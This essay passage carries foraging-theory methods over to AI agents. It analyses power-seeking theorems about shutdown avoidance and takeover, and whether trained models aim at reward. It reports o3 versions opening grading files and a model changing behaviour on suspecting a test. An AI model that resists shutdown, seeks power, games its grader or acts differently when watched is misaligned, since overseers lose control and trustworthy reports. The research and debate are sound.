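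Caramês, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries*, support this reply by analyzing a simpler problem in which a searcher moves between two circles. The inner circle represents the searcher's last meal, and the outer one represents all other food. If the searcher's starting distance from the inner circle is a small fraction $\delta$ of that circle's radius, its efficiency scales as $\delta^{-1/2}$ for $\alpha = 1$ (the inverse-square walk) and as $\delta^{-1/4}$ for $\alpha = 0.5$ or 1.5. Shrinking $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the inverse-square walk's advantage about three times larger. Caramês and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no rigorous proof for the original problem in two or more dimensions.

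The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Levernier and colleagues had already noted the exception in 2020. It holds only if food reappears almost instantly in the same place, the searcher starts again almost within reach of it, and the searcher's steps are tiny compared with its detection distance. Even then, a searcher that could choose where to start would do best to stay put and eat the same item indefinitely. Before applying this model to albatrosses, biologists would have to show that albatrosses meet its conditions.

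Guinard and Korman (2020) proved in *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes* that, in a finite two-dimensional area, an inverse-square walk finds sparse targets of any size efficiently, even if the searcher can detect them only intermittently. Walks with other values of $\alpha$ do badly on either large targets or small ones. The inverse-square walk is therefore an excellent choice for some search problems, but this doesn't show that selection shaped albatrosses to solve any of them.

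### Rules for a fair test

Researchers should measure constraints separately from the behavior they want to explain. Cowie needed direct measurements of how much energy his birds used in travelling and searching. The albatross researchers needed to know when each bird left its nest and whether it landed only to feed.

Researchers should also fix the currency in advance, or estimate it from other data, as Nonacs and Dill did with colony growth. A researcher may still revise a model that fails, since the first guess about what an animal maximizes will often be wrong. But the researcher must then test the revised model on new data, having used the old data to revise it.

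A test should compare rival models that make different predictions. Suppose an animal is 95% likely to stay longer after longer trips if it maximizes its rate of intake, and 90% likely to do so if it follows some rule of thumb. Observing longer stays then raises the odds of maximization by only about 6%. Barash's bluebird experiment had this weakness, because both obvious explanations predicted that aggression would fall. At least one model should assume that the animal isn't optimizing, or the test can only show which optimality model is best.

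A model should predict numerical values as well as the direction of change, and researchers should say beforehand how large an error would count as a failure. When the optimum is flat, a forager can stay in a patch much too long and still eat almost as much as possible, so researchers need to specify whether they are predicting the animal's behavior or how well it performs. They should check individuals as well as averages.

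Finally, researchers have to count the failures as well as the successes. A report on the digger wasps of New Hampshire alone would have shown a complete success. Orzack and Sober proposed collecting 40 or 50 properly designed tests of different traits and counting how many supported optimality. If 45 out of 50 did, they would accept that selection alone explains most traits above the molecular level. They admitted that it isn't always clear what counts as a separate test, for instance when two traits are correlated or two populations are closely related. The existing tallies of foraging studies can't replace such a count, because most of those studies tested only predictions about directions or averages.

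### Testing trained systems

These rules are easier to follow with small trained agents than with animals. Engineers write down the training reward, so they don't have to infer the currency from behavior. They can also read the code to see how a simulated environment works. If the environment is small enough, they can compute the best policy exactly. By saving copies of the network during training, they can check whether its behavior is still changing. Pierce and Ollason's objection that no one can say what is being maximized is weak here if the claim is about the training objective. A claim about the goal the agent has learned still needs separate evidence.

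In larger environments nobody can compute the optimum, so researchers compare an agent with the best policy they have found. An agent that does worse than this policy is not optimal, but one that matches it may not be optimal either.

Engineers can also repeat training from different random starting weights and treat each run as an individual in Orzack and Sober's test. The foraging study by Wispinski and colleagues had three agents at each discount factor, which is few for this purpose. If one run in five produced a different policy, there would be about a 50% chance that none of three runs showed it. Engineers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

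Researchers can then test rival explanations by changing one feature of the environment at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin and let the agent pass through the wall. Biologists can do this with animals too, but they can't raise the same animal again with a different history. Brown and Young could vary the order in which agents learned their goals, and found that the order affected the agents' later choices.

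Large language models raise several of the same problems. Developers often keep the mix of training data and rewards secret, so an outside researcher may not know the objective or which situations training covered. Most researchers also can't afford to repeat the training from scratch. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times measures that model precisely, but all the answers come from a single training run, so they count as only one sample for a claim about what training tends to produce.

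The wording of a test can also suggest the behavior it is supposed to detect. Austin and colleagues found that meaningful names for actions change how much language models explore, even when the rewards stay the same. A model trained on text about the marginal value theorem might recognize a foraging problem and apply the formula, or copy the overstaying reported in experiments on people. In either case, its choices would show little about whether training had made it good at maximizing reward in unfamiliar problems.

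One remedy is to write several versions of a test with the same payoffs but different wording, including some in which the wording points toward the worse option. The results support an optimality model if the agent's choices follow the payoffs in every version, but not if they follow the wording. The same check is useful for experiments on whether language models resist shutdown, where a prompt that stresses the importance of finishing a task may produce the resistance by itself. Researchers should choose the versions before seeing any results and report all of them, because with enough prompts they could probably find one that produces almost any behavior.

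## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The prediction that capable AI agents will seek power predates any experiment on whether they resist shutdown. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system would try to survive, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea as *instrumental convergence*. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips while it is switched off, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on.

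Bostrom's version is that things like survival and resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The first claim can be true without the second. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

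Turner and colleagues formalized the idea. They assumed that an agent does whatever is optimal for its reward function, and proved results about which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

### Measuring power

Suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left path leads to a bay where a technician will switch the robot off permanently. The right path leads to a hall with doors to a kitchen, a library and a garage. The robot can't stay in the hall, and once it enters a room it can never leave.

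Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its *visit distribution*, which lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that goes left makes 1 discounted visit to the fork and 9 to the shutdown state, while a robot that goes to the kitchen makes 1 to the fork, 0.9 to the hall and 8.1 to the kitchen. The return is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward.

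The building's layout determines which visit distributions the robot can achieve (here there are four), and the reward function determines which of them is best.

A state's *power*, which Turner and colleagues write as POWER, measures how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

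$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the optimal policy from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the robot can collect only the shutdown reward, which averages 1/2. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Going right therefore seeks more power than going left. The kitchen also has a power of 1/2, so by this definition a robot locked in the kitchen has no more power than one that is switched off. Power here means how well an agent can achieve a range of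 goals, and control over people counts only if it helps with that.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward function gave 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state would have the highest power.

### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every *permutation* of its rewards among the states. The resulting reward functions form its *orbit*. They say that one action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favor the first as favor the second.

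Suppose the robot maximizes its long-run average reward, so that only the four places where it can end up matter. Suppose also that the rewards of these places are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and the robot should always end up wherever the 4 is. Shutdown has the 4 in six of the assignments, because the other three rewards can go to the three rooms in six ways. In the other 18, a room has the 4, so the robot should avoid shutdown.

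Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for 75% of the assignments. The sizes of the rewards don't matter as long as no two are equal. With $k$ rooms instead of three, the share is $k/(k+1)$, which is 99% for 99 rooms.

Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of endings available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive for now, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

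The robot should also avoid the kitchen in 18 of the 24 assignments, the same number as for shutdown. In general, agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up in any *particular* state where they could stay forever. As Turner and colleagues point out, a robot that can move freely around a room will tend not to stay forever at the room's exact center, but it may still pass through the center on its way somewhere else. It can't pass through shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown completely.

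Discounting weakens the tendency. With a discount factor below 1, the reward in the hall also matters, because the robot has to spend a step there. If all the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the share of reward functions that favor going right is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

This is close to 75% when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and 62.5% when $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is 50%, because the robot only compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the hall. Another theorem by Turner and colleagues holds at every discount factor, but it requires the layout on the right to contain an exact copy of the layout on the left. This building doesn't meet that condition, because the robot can stay in the shutdown state as soon as it gets there but can't stay in the hall.

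Acting optimally can also mean not seeking power. A state's power is an average over reward functions, so it can be high because a few of them make the state extremely valuable. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going to the more powerful state is suboptimal under most reward functions.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a result about avoiding shutdown. Its claim that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture.

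### Agents that don't optimize

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that much the same result holds without optimality.

They consider any procedure that takes in a parameter $\theta$, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth, and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed rearrangement of $\theta$ makes it favor $B$ whenever it favored $A$ before. It is $n$-retargetable if $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same new parameter twice. The theorem says that in every orbit,

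$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : p(A \mid \theta') > p(B \mid \theta')\},$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". To prove it, take each parameter that favors $A$ and apply the $n$ rearrangements. This gives $n$ parameters that favor $B$, and no two starting parameters share any of them, so there must be at least $n$ times as many.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six assignments. The table shows the chance that Pac-Man survives under four procedures. The noisy chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is the outcome's worth. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. The last column, which isn't from their paper, is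 for a satisficer that considers death first and takes it if it is worth at least 3.

| Value of death (two assignments each) | Optimizer | Noisy chooser | Satisficer, random pick | Satisficer, death considered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 0% |

The noisy chooser, like the optimizer, favors survival in four of the six assignments. The satisficer that picks at random favors survival in two and is indifferent in the other four. All three survive two-thirds of the time on average. Their choices depend only on what each outcome is worth, and across the six assignments every outcome is worth 10, 5 and 0 equally often. Each procedure therefore chooses each outcome a third of the time, and two of the three outcomes involve survival. For the same reason, an agent that always picks the worst outcome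 also survives two-thirds of the time.

The satisficer in the last column behaves differently because its choice also depends on the order in which it considers the outcomes. It accepts death in four of the six assignments, but would always survive if it considered death last. Simon's original satisficer also takes the first acceptable option, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. Whether satisficing makes an agent less likely to avoid shutdown depends on how the agent searches, since an agent that considers shutdown early and finds it acceptable may never consider the other options.

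### A learning agent in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also applied their theorem to learning, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They considered an agent rewarded at the end of each episode for the items it holds, with a separate value for each kind of item, and asked whether training would produce an agent that leaves the first room. They answered by argument, without training any agents.

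DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room. Rearranging the items' values can't change that, so DQN isn't retargetable away from the first room.

An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would be able to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if it produced an agent that stayed in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make the agent leave. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that this is true in general, and that agents will increasingly tend to seek power as training methods improve.

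This could well be right, but it depends on training responding similarly when rewards move from one outcome to another. It may not, because some outcomes are much easier to learn about than others. Suppose the delivery robot could reach the shutdown bay in one step but had to cross an obstacle course to reach the hall. An untrained robot might never get across, and it would then learn to go to the shutdown bay regardless of where the highest reward was. Researchers can check for this by moving the rewards and training again. Krakovna and Kramár have since extended the power-seeking argument to trained agents, while Turner now rejects reasoning about such agents from optimal policies.

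Some procedures aren't retargetable at all. Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is a "stubborn" rule that makes the same choice whatever the parameter is.

It also matters what the agent is choosing between. The first room of the game has five possible actions. Suppose that all of them kill the player except climbing down a ladder. A procedure that is retargetable over actions, such as one that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, will tend to choose one of the four fatal actions. A procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes will tend to climb down, because most outcomes require surviving. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first procedure to turning a steering wheel at random and the second to driving to a random destination. The theorem therefore predicts survival only for agents competent enough to reach the outcomes they select.

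### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

The delivery robot avoids shutdown by turning right, which harms nobody. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't connect avoiding shutdown to the catastrophe people worry about. To make that connection, one has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Turner and colleagues' argument for this is their conjecture about resources.

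Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without destroying its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

Avoiding shutdown can also lower the robot's reward, which the basic count ignores. Suppose rewards are again independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that going right reduces the robot's average reward by 0.3, perhaps because it has to keep fighting off the technician. The share of reward functions for which going right is optimal then falls from 75% to 45%. With 1,000 rooms instead of three, it falls from 99.9% to 70%. Adding more rooms can't raise the share above 70%, because even a room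 with the highest possible reward yields only 0.7 after the reduction.

Few randomly chosen reward functions would include caring about other people, as a defender of the theorems could point out, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

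Thorstad is fairly optimistic about the goals that training will produce. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do. In the bandit experiments by Schmied and colleagues, for example, the largest Gemma 2 model usually identified the button its instructions called for and then pressed a different one.

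### Dreamland

Thorstad also shows that the same kind of counting can favor a harmless result. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a region of many states. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the bay on the left leads to a Dreamland with 100 states, and the robot can stay in any of them indefinitely. There are now 103 places where it could end up. The best one is in Dreamland for 100 out of every 103 assignments of distinct rewards, so going left and staying in Dreamland forever is optimal for about 97% of them.

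Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They could accept the prediction, but then engineers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and value them about equally. But then the number of states shouldn't matter, and shutdown looked unattractive because of the number of states.

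The reply that Dreamland's states are all much the same seems right, and it weakens the argument but does not refute it. If the robot values all of Dreamland equally, Dreamland counts as one option, and entering it is the best choice in only 25% of assignments. If the robot also values the three rooms equally, the figure is 50%. The result depends on how many differences the agent might care about. A useful delivery robot has to care which room it delivers to but has no reason to care which sheep it is counting. Likewise, engineers can retarget a robot by changing its reward only if the reward distinguishes between the outcomes. However, deciding which differences count requires some knowledge of the agent's likely goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

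Thorstad's deeper objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He considers someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, one of the crimes has the highest value. But upbringing and moral learning made some values much more likely than others, so this count doesn't show that the person has a 75% chance of being a criminal, or was lucky to turn out decent.

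The theorems don't resolve this objection, because they don't describe how agents get their goals. The count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but it should carry less weight as they learn more about how the agent was trained.

### When options can't be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that most agents would want power. He assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, and measures its power by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) available to it. He then asks what the agent would do if its goals were random, assuming that each outcome is equally likely to be one it values, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

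If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and others as well, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. The agent is certain to choose it if the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. More money or energy might have this effect if it helped with every possible goal.

Tarsney's argument for survival is that staying on gives an agent at least as many options as being switched off, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same result by choosing to do nothing. This argument doesn't depend on counting states. The same reasoning weakens Thorstad's Dreamland example, in which the agent must choose between Dreamland and the alternatives immediately. If the agent could enter Dreamland later, it would keep more options by staying out for now.

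Gallow finds such results uninteresting if power just means being able to pursue one's goals without giving anything up. Free birthday candles would also be useful in that sense, but we shouldn't expect superintelligent robots to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results predict more than this, since an agent should accept at least a small risk to reach a position that improves its options in every direction.

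But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

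| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't tell which position most agents would choose without knowing which type is more common.

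This problem disappears if an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0. If its expected utility without seeking power is 0.5, it should accept up to a 50% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power. If its expected utility is already 0.95, it should accept a risk of at most 5%.

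Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about a future in which one AI system has a realistic chance of controlling almost everything, and much less informative about a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants. The results partly answer Thorstad's objection about the missing step by describing conditions under which agents with very different goals would want extreme power.

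An agent can want power for itself without wanting to take it from others. Tarsney gives the example of very deferential friends ordering pizza. Each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent with random goals would want to disempower others, and he doesn't argue that real AI agents will have goals that are close to random.

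### What random desires favor

Gallow also starts with random desires, but he lets an agent care about both an outcome and how it gets there. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to acquire more computers, even if they would help later. Gallow assumes that the agent's desires about different possible worlds are independent, and that each world is equally likely to satisfy the agent.

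Under these assumptions, for any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is compatible with the 75% figure for the delivery robot. The robot is as likely to prefer shutdown to the kitchen as the kitchen to shutdown, and the same is true when shutdown is compared with the library or the garage. But the robot chooses shutdown only if it prefers it to all three rooms, which happens a quarter of the time.

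Gallow finds three biases. First, under a somewhat stronger assumption about how desires vary, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain result will sometimes lead to exactly what the agent wants most, while an action with many possible results will usually have an average value in the middle. Second, the agent tends to preserve its desires in many simple decisions, because if they changed, it might later choose something it doesn't want now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Third, the agent tends to choose actions that lead to more choices later.

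A bias toward options that leave more choices for later can make an agent less likely to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If it can play up to nine times, it has ten plans, from never playing to playing all nine times. Nine of these plans begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to follow each plan would play at least once 90% of the time. Overall, it would survive only about half the time.

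Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the claim that a superintelligent agent would probably cause a catastrophe. Removing humans might give an agent more choices or fewer, since other agents often create choices. A plan to remove them might also depend on how people responded, which would leave more to chance.

His conclusion depends on the assumption that desires about different worlds are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that values a world with a billion paperclips will probably also value a similar world with a billion and one. Goals with this structure could give an agent more reason to acquire resources than random desires do, but showing this would again require knowing something about the agent's goals.

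### Comparison with foraging models

Given one currency, the marginal value theorem predicts how long a forager should stay in a patch. The power-seeking theorems instead count how many currencies would favor an action in a given environment. They don't predict how hard a particular agent will try to avoid shutdown, how much it will gain by doing so, or whether it will avoid shutdown at all.

An optimal action can be only slightly better than the alternatives. If the delivery robot's rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal 75% of the time, but in about 13% of those cases it is better by less than 0.1. Animals often miss an optimum when the mistake does them little harm, and trained agents may do the same.

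A test also has to cover many agents with different goals, because a single robot is only 1.5 times as likely to avoid shutdown if the chance is 75% as it is if the chance is even. Researchers would need to train many robots with the rewards in different places and count how many avoid shutdown.

Foraging models were most reliable when they predicted a direction that didn't depend on the exact currency, such as longer stays after longer trips. The power-seeking theorems also predict a direction, and they cover a huge range of currencies. But they give every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, however strange the resulting goal. Suppose a hungry great tit can pick up a mealworm, a pebble, a leaf or a twig. In 18 of the 24 ways of assigning four different values to these objects, the best choice is something other than the mealworm. The bird takes the mealworm because natural selection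 has made it value food. Similarly, predicting what a trained agent will do requires knowing which goals its training is likely to have produced.

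## Whether trained agents pursue their reward

If a trained agent wants reward, a modeler can predict what it will do in a new situation by working out what would earn the most reward there. Suppose engineers move the cleaning robot to an office with a button that adds 1,000 points to its score. A robot that wants points should press the button as soon as it learns what the button does. A robot that wants clean floors has no reason to press it, and a robot with only sweeping habits will probably sweep around it. All three could have earned the same scores in training, but the training reward predicts only the first robot's behavior in the office.

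### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, at first defended using optimal policies to reason about trained agents. He did so in an online exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher.

Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents that seek things like survival. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent developed. A highly intelligent planner that had no goals yet would probably come to seek such things if it were trained on a random reward function. A neural network with random starting weights would more likely get stuck early and never learn to represent goals. Turner agreed that the path of training mattered.

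Ngo then argued that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. For example, the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have babies born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, but conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover agents that store their values in a table, which nobody uses for serious applications. He also argued that anyone who expects a system to be safe in practice but unsafe at the optimum should be able to explain why training will stop short of it.

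Ngo answered that an optimal policy in a complicated environment is more like a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation than like skill, and that the two resemble each other only in very simple cases. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, would not take over the world.

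Turner's best argument used an analogy to chess. You can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let you checkmate him in two moves, even if you don't know how he will open the game. Similarly, if people can see that an agent would achieve most goals better by staying switched on, a superintelligent agent can see it too. This fits the evidence that animals and learning algorithms avoid serious mistakes more reliably than minor ones.

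But the chess prediction works because we know Kasparov wants to win. Ngo's last objection was that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions engineers might write. For example, gradient descent might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan toward outcomes. A rule-following agent could score well on almost any reward function without having a reason to seek power.

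Turner later accepted that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and called the failure to listen a serious error. In May 2023, Turner added a warning to a 2019 post explaining the power-seeking theorems. The warning described the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner still thinks the theorems offer some insight into agents that plan with goals of their own. In this interpretation, the theorems' reward functions represent learned goals, so applying the theorems requires knowing which goals training produces.

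### Reward as a cause and as a goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner compares reward to a learning rate that varies between experiences, because training uses reward only to change the weights. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to the action.

Suppose the cleaning robot sees dust, moves toward it and earns points. The update strengthens whatever made the robot move toward dust, perhaps a dust detector connected to its wheels. It doesn't strengthen a desire for points unless thoughts about points helped produce the movement. If the robot has never pressed the button in the office, no update has reinforced pressing it. If the robot wants clean floors and understands how training works, it has a reason to avoid the button, because the 1,000 points would reinforce pressing buttons and make it less interested in floors.

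This argument shows that reward doesn't have to become the agent's goal. Whether it does depends on how often thoughts about reward help produce high-scoring actions. In a simple robot, they never do. A language model, however, has been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. While writing a program, it might guess that the hidden tests include an empty list, handle that case and score higher. The update then strengthens the habit of guessing what the tests contain. The process Turner describes can therefore produce an agent that aims at reward.

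### Why strong training might favor aiming at reward

A competent agent that understands its training and aims at reward will score well in every training environment, so more varied training won't eliminate that goal.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning should select for reasoning about reward over behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The following example shows how this could happen, though it isn't from that model.

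Suppose training lasts for a million episodes, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own successful habit, which the agent initially tries in 1 of every 100 episodes there. The agent could also succeed in any environment by working out what the grader rewards, but it initially tries this in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. Each success makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. The table shows how often the agent would try each approach at these starting rates.

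| Number of environments | Tries of each local habit | Tries of working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With ten environments, the local habits get much more reinforcement and will probably take over first. With 1,000, the general strategy gets ten times as much reinforcement as any one habit, even though it started out far rarer. If it had started out ten times rarer still, training would have needed ten times as many environments to compensate. In *Physics of RL*, the boundary between the two outcomes is also roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so more diversity can make up for a lower starting probability.

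The example assumes that a success in one environment raises the probability of the general strategy by the same amount in all the others. If what the agent learns in one environment transfers poorly to others, the strategy loses most of its advantage.

Reward seeking also isn't the only general strategy. "Do what the user asked" works across environments too, and a model that has already learned to follow instructions may start out using it far more often. Diverse training environments favor both strategies over narrow habits, but not one over the other. The two earn different scores only when the grader makes a mistake, such as accepting a program that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. A reward-seeking model will exploit such mistakes, so each one gives it an advantage.

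Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do as well as possible under the selection that training applies, and finds no particular reason to single it out. It also says it is far from certain that any of these motivations will arise. Engineers can use *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit or request the behavior the grader actually rewards, including cheating. A model that simply follows instructions then scores about as well as one that seeks reward.

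### Animals don't pursue fitness

Animal behavior seems to support Turner's view. Natural selection favors fitness, but animals pursue food, warmth and mates. A great tit doesn't try to maximize its number of grandchildren. If so much selection didn't produce animals that pursue fitness, perhaps training won't produce networks that pursue reward.

Foraging models often predict animals' behavior, at least roughly, because they assume that animals maximize a proxy for fitness, such as energy gained per minute. The predictions work when an animal pursues something close to that proxy, which it does because this usually raised its ancestors' fitness. For a machine, the training reward corresponds to fitness, and the learned goal corresponds to the animal's appetite for food. The success of foraging models is therefore evidence that a modeler can predict an agent from what it pursues, but much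 weaker evidence that a modeler can predict it from the quantity that shaped it, especially in a new environment. For example, a mayfly may lay its eggs on a road instead of in water because it pursues polarized light.

However, reward differs from fitness in two ways. A network can read about its own reward, which a bird can't do with fitness. Some coding agents can also open the file that grades them. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model opened such a file, or searched for information about the grader, in up to a third of samples on some tests.

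Feedback on reward also comes much sooner than feedback on fitness. An animal's number of grandchildren is known only after it has made most of its decisions, too late for its brain to learn from the result. A network gets its reward at the end of an episode and is then updated. A model that guesses what its grader wants can have thousands of chances to learn which guesses earn more reward.

Many people understand evolution, but few of them try to have as many children as possible. They learn about fitness after evolution has already given them other desires, and selection has had only a few generations to act on what they do with the knowledge. In this respect, they are more like a network that learns about its reward after training. Animals and people therefore provide little evidence about whether a network that knows about its reward throughout training will pursue it.

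### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety organization) and OpenAI, tests whether models aim at reward. The researchers gave models the contrasting beliefs described earlier, in which the grader wants one thing and someone else wants another.

They started with trivial coding style choices, such as whether a program should put text in single or double quotation marks. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including blog posts, news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double, while the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate behavior they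 had read about.

If $R$ is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: single, users: double}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: double, users: single}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm makes it possible to compare styles that a model uses rarely with styles it uses almost all the time.

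Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier, but models can recognize this as a test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between grader and user and submitted code in the user's style, so its choice doesn't show what it would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party and got misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

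The researchers tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it measured the version trained to please users as slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already favored the grader. Still, the result is a reason to trust changes between two measurements more than any single measurement.

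### What changed during o3's training

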